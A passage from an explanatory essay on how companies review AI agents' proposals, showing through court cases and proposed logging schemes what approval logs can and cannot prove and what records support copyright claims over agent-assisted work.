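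Standing approval within limits saves more time. The manufacturer might let the agent place orders under $2,000 with known suppliers if the quantity is within 20% of the usual one. The order for 5,000 seals would then stop for review. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement, in which the agent continues routine work within declared limits and pauses where human judgement matters. If such limits covered 800 of the day's proposals, the other 160 would take about 27 hours at ten minutes each, so the manufacturer would need four reviewers instead of 20. Its contracts would be just as binding, because commercial law doesn't require anyone to look at each order. But a standing approval to reject applicants would leave those decisions solely automated, and an engineer can't give standing approval to drawings that don't exist yet.

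The manufacturer could also fully review a few classes of action. One working day would cover only 36 proposals: 12 job applications at ten minutes each, 20 large purchase orders at three minutes each and four changes to safety code at 75 minutes each. One person is unlikely to be qualified to review all three kinds, so the company would have to divide the day among a recruiter, a buyer and a programmer. If they did the work properly, the applicants would get real reviews and the company would have a better defence to a negligence claim, but it still wouldn't own the code. The valve and the structural drawing would need human engineers at the design stage, well before the approval step.

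Somebody has to decide which proposals belong in those classes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that if an AI system decides, it can make the same kind of mistake the review was meant to catch, and if people decide, they use up the time the company was trying to save. Defining the classes by simple facts avoids much of this difficulty, because software can tell whether an action sends a rejection letter or spends more than $10,000 without judging whether the action is wise.

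*Flow-by-Flow* concludes that the amount of work entering review must not exceed what reviewers can handle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests a maximum load for each reviewer, and says that a company that exceeds it should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The manufacturer could apply this to hiring without slowing down anything else. If its recruiter had two hours a day for applications, the agent could propose no more than 12 rejections a day and would hold the rest until the next day. The step would meet the legal test, but the manufacturer could reject applicants only as fast as the recruiter could review them.

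### What a log can prove

According to *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a company with the right technical protections can show that nobody has altered an approval record and that the record existed by a certain time. The record still doesn't prove that the approver understood the consequences or that the approval was legally valid.

Logs are better for disproving a review than for proving one. In the *Bock* case, the firm's computer records showed that Gulko had the complaint open for four seconds. He handled 673 complaints that day. McNulty said there was nothing wrong with automation, since the law "does not mandate drudgery or enshrine outmoded business methods". But he held that a lawyer who signs a complaint must have written it or read it carefully, and must have made a reasonable inquiry into the claim. Four seconds wasn't long enough for any inquiry. The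 firm lost even though Gulko had rejected ten of the 673 complaints.

A reviewer can't have read a file for longer than it was open, but may have read it for less time or not at all. McNulty said he might have given the four seconds the file was open less weight if Gulko had learned about the card agreement or the transfer of the debt in some other way. An engineer who has worked on a design for a month could therefore defend a very short final check if there was evidence of that work.

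The missing review can itself be a legal wrong. Bock complained that the firm had falsely implied that a lawyer was involved, and he could win without proving that he didn't owe the money. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reports that a court later ruled that the lack of meaningful lawyer involvement was a concrete enough injury for him to sue. The rule comes from a US debt collection statute, so it doesn't apply to every careless approval.

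The number of decisions someone made is weaker evidence of whether they reviewed each one properly than the time they spent on each. In *Marwan Youssef Albathani v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (2003), the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit considered the case of a Lebanese man whose asylum appeal had been rejected in one line by a member of the immigration board. On 31 October 2002, the same member had decided more than 50 cases, or one every ten minutes over nine hours. The judges said that nobody could review the record of the man's hearing in ten minutes. The court still refused to infer "from these numbers alone" that the board wasn't doing the required review, though it said that evidence of systematic violations would make "a different case". It also found that any error would have been harmless, because there was a sound basis for rejecting the appeal.

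The figures came from the Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed*. The Justice Department objected that the date on a decision showed when the board mailed it, not necessarily when the member decided it. An approval log can mislead in the same way. A recruiter who reads 12 applications during the morning and enters all the decisions at noon may appear to have spent five seconds on each.

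The pump manufacturer's log looks more like Gulko's. The employee had not been involved in any of the five proposals before, and the CV was in another system. In 2016 the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, took action against Pressler and Pressler partly because its lawyers sometimes spent less than 30 seconds on a case. The firm and two of its partners had to pay $1 million. The order also required the firm to review documents about each debt before suing and to keep an electronic record showing that it followed proper procedures.

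A useful record of a review would show which documents the reviewer opened, what they asked and why they decided as they did. A note about a two-year gap in the applicant's CV is hard to write without opening the CV, but a reviewer can tick a box labelled "I have reviewed the file" without opening anything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends planting known errors among the proposals and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Catching 18 out of 20 would be good evidence that a recruiter usually pays attention, though it wouldn't prove that they did so for a particular applicant.

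The company also has to know whether its log is complete. Brömme proposes measuring this as C = M/N, where N is the number of events that should have produced a record and M is the number that did. Suppose the manufacturer requires approval for every order over $10,000. If its purchasing system shows 40 such orders and the log contains approvals for 37, C is 37/40, or 92.5%. The 40 has to come from the purchasing system because orders that bypassed approval don't appear in the approval log. Brömme would also require a record of every rejected proposal.

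Kainan and Hershman propose attaching a signed statement to each finished code change, listing the agent's sessions and including a digital fingerprint of each session's log so that anyone could detect later alterations. Software could block a change if the statement is missing or names no human reviewer. This would make it much easier to find out which instructions led to which code. But a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the contents are true, and the reviewer field holds only a login or an email address. In their example of a developer working with an agent, the same person is both the accountable owner and the reviewer. A nuclear quality standard described in *Bridging the Gap* wouldn't allow this, because it requires someone other than the originator to verify the work.

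### Proving who contributed what

A company that wants a copyright needs records of what people added. Justus advises companies to document both the code their programmers write and the agent's suggestions they reject, because rejections can show creative direction and control. Records of rejections seem most useful when many of the rejected options would have worked. If an employee picks 12 of 300 pictures for a calendar, a record of the other 288 helps show that the employee made a real selection. A record that an employee rejected six pieces of code because they failed a test shows competence but little creativity. Justus also warns that no court has yet tested the tools meant to label each line of code as human or AI.

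Process records can also defeat a claim to authorship. Kainan and Hershman's sample session log begins with a short request for a standard way to limit how many orders a system accepts. Within a minute, the agent reports that it has added the code. Unless the other sessions behind that change showed that the developer contributed more, a rival could use the log to argue that the developer supplied an idea and the agent wrote the expression.

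The records have to exist from the start. Keirsey's company won its registration because its software had recorded the edits and the company could show a video of the whole process. In a case the Beijing Internet Court announced in September 2025, a man named Zhou claimed copyright in an AI-generated picture of a cat pendant but had kept no record of how he made it. He tried to recreate the process during the lawsuit. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, the court rejected this as an "after-the-fact simulation", and Zhou lost again on appeal. One of the court's judges recommended keeping prompts, sketches and records of what the user selected and modified.

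Memory is not a reliable way to establish who wrote what. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) cites research in which people later misremembered whether ideas and text had come from them or from an AI system, especially when both had worked on the same piece. An honest employee could remember writing a paragraph that the agent wrote.

Companies may also delete the records too soon. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping the logs of high-risk systems, but a copyright dispute can start decades after someone writes the code. *Bridging the Gap* suggests keeping full logs of recent work and simplified or compressed versions of older logs, which saves space but may lose the prompts and edits that an author would need. Kainan and Hershman's signed statement would survive the deletion of a log, but nobody could use the fingerprint to recover what the programmer typed.
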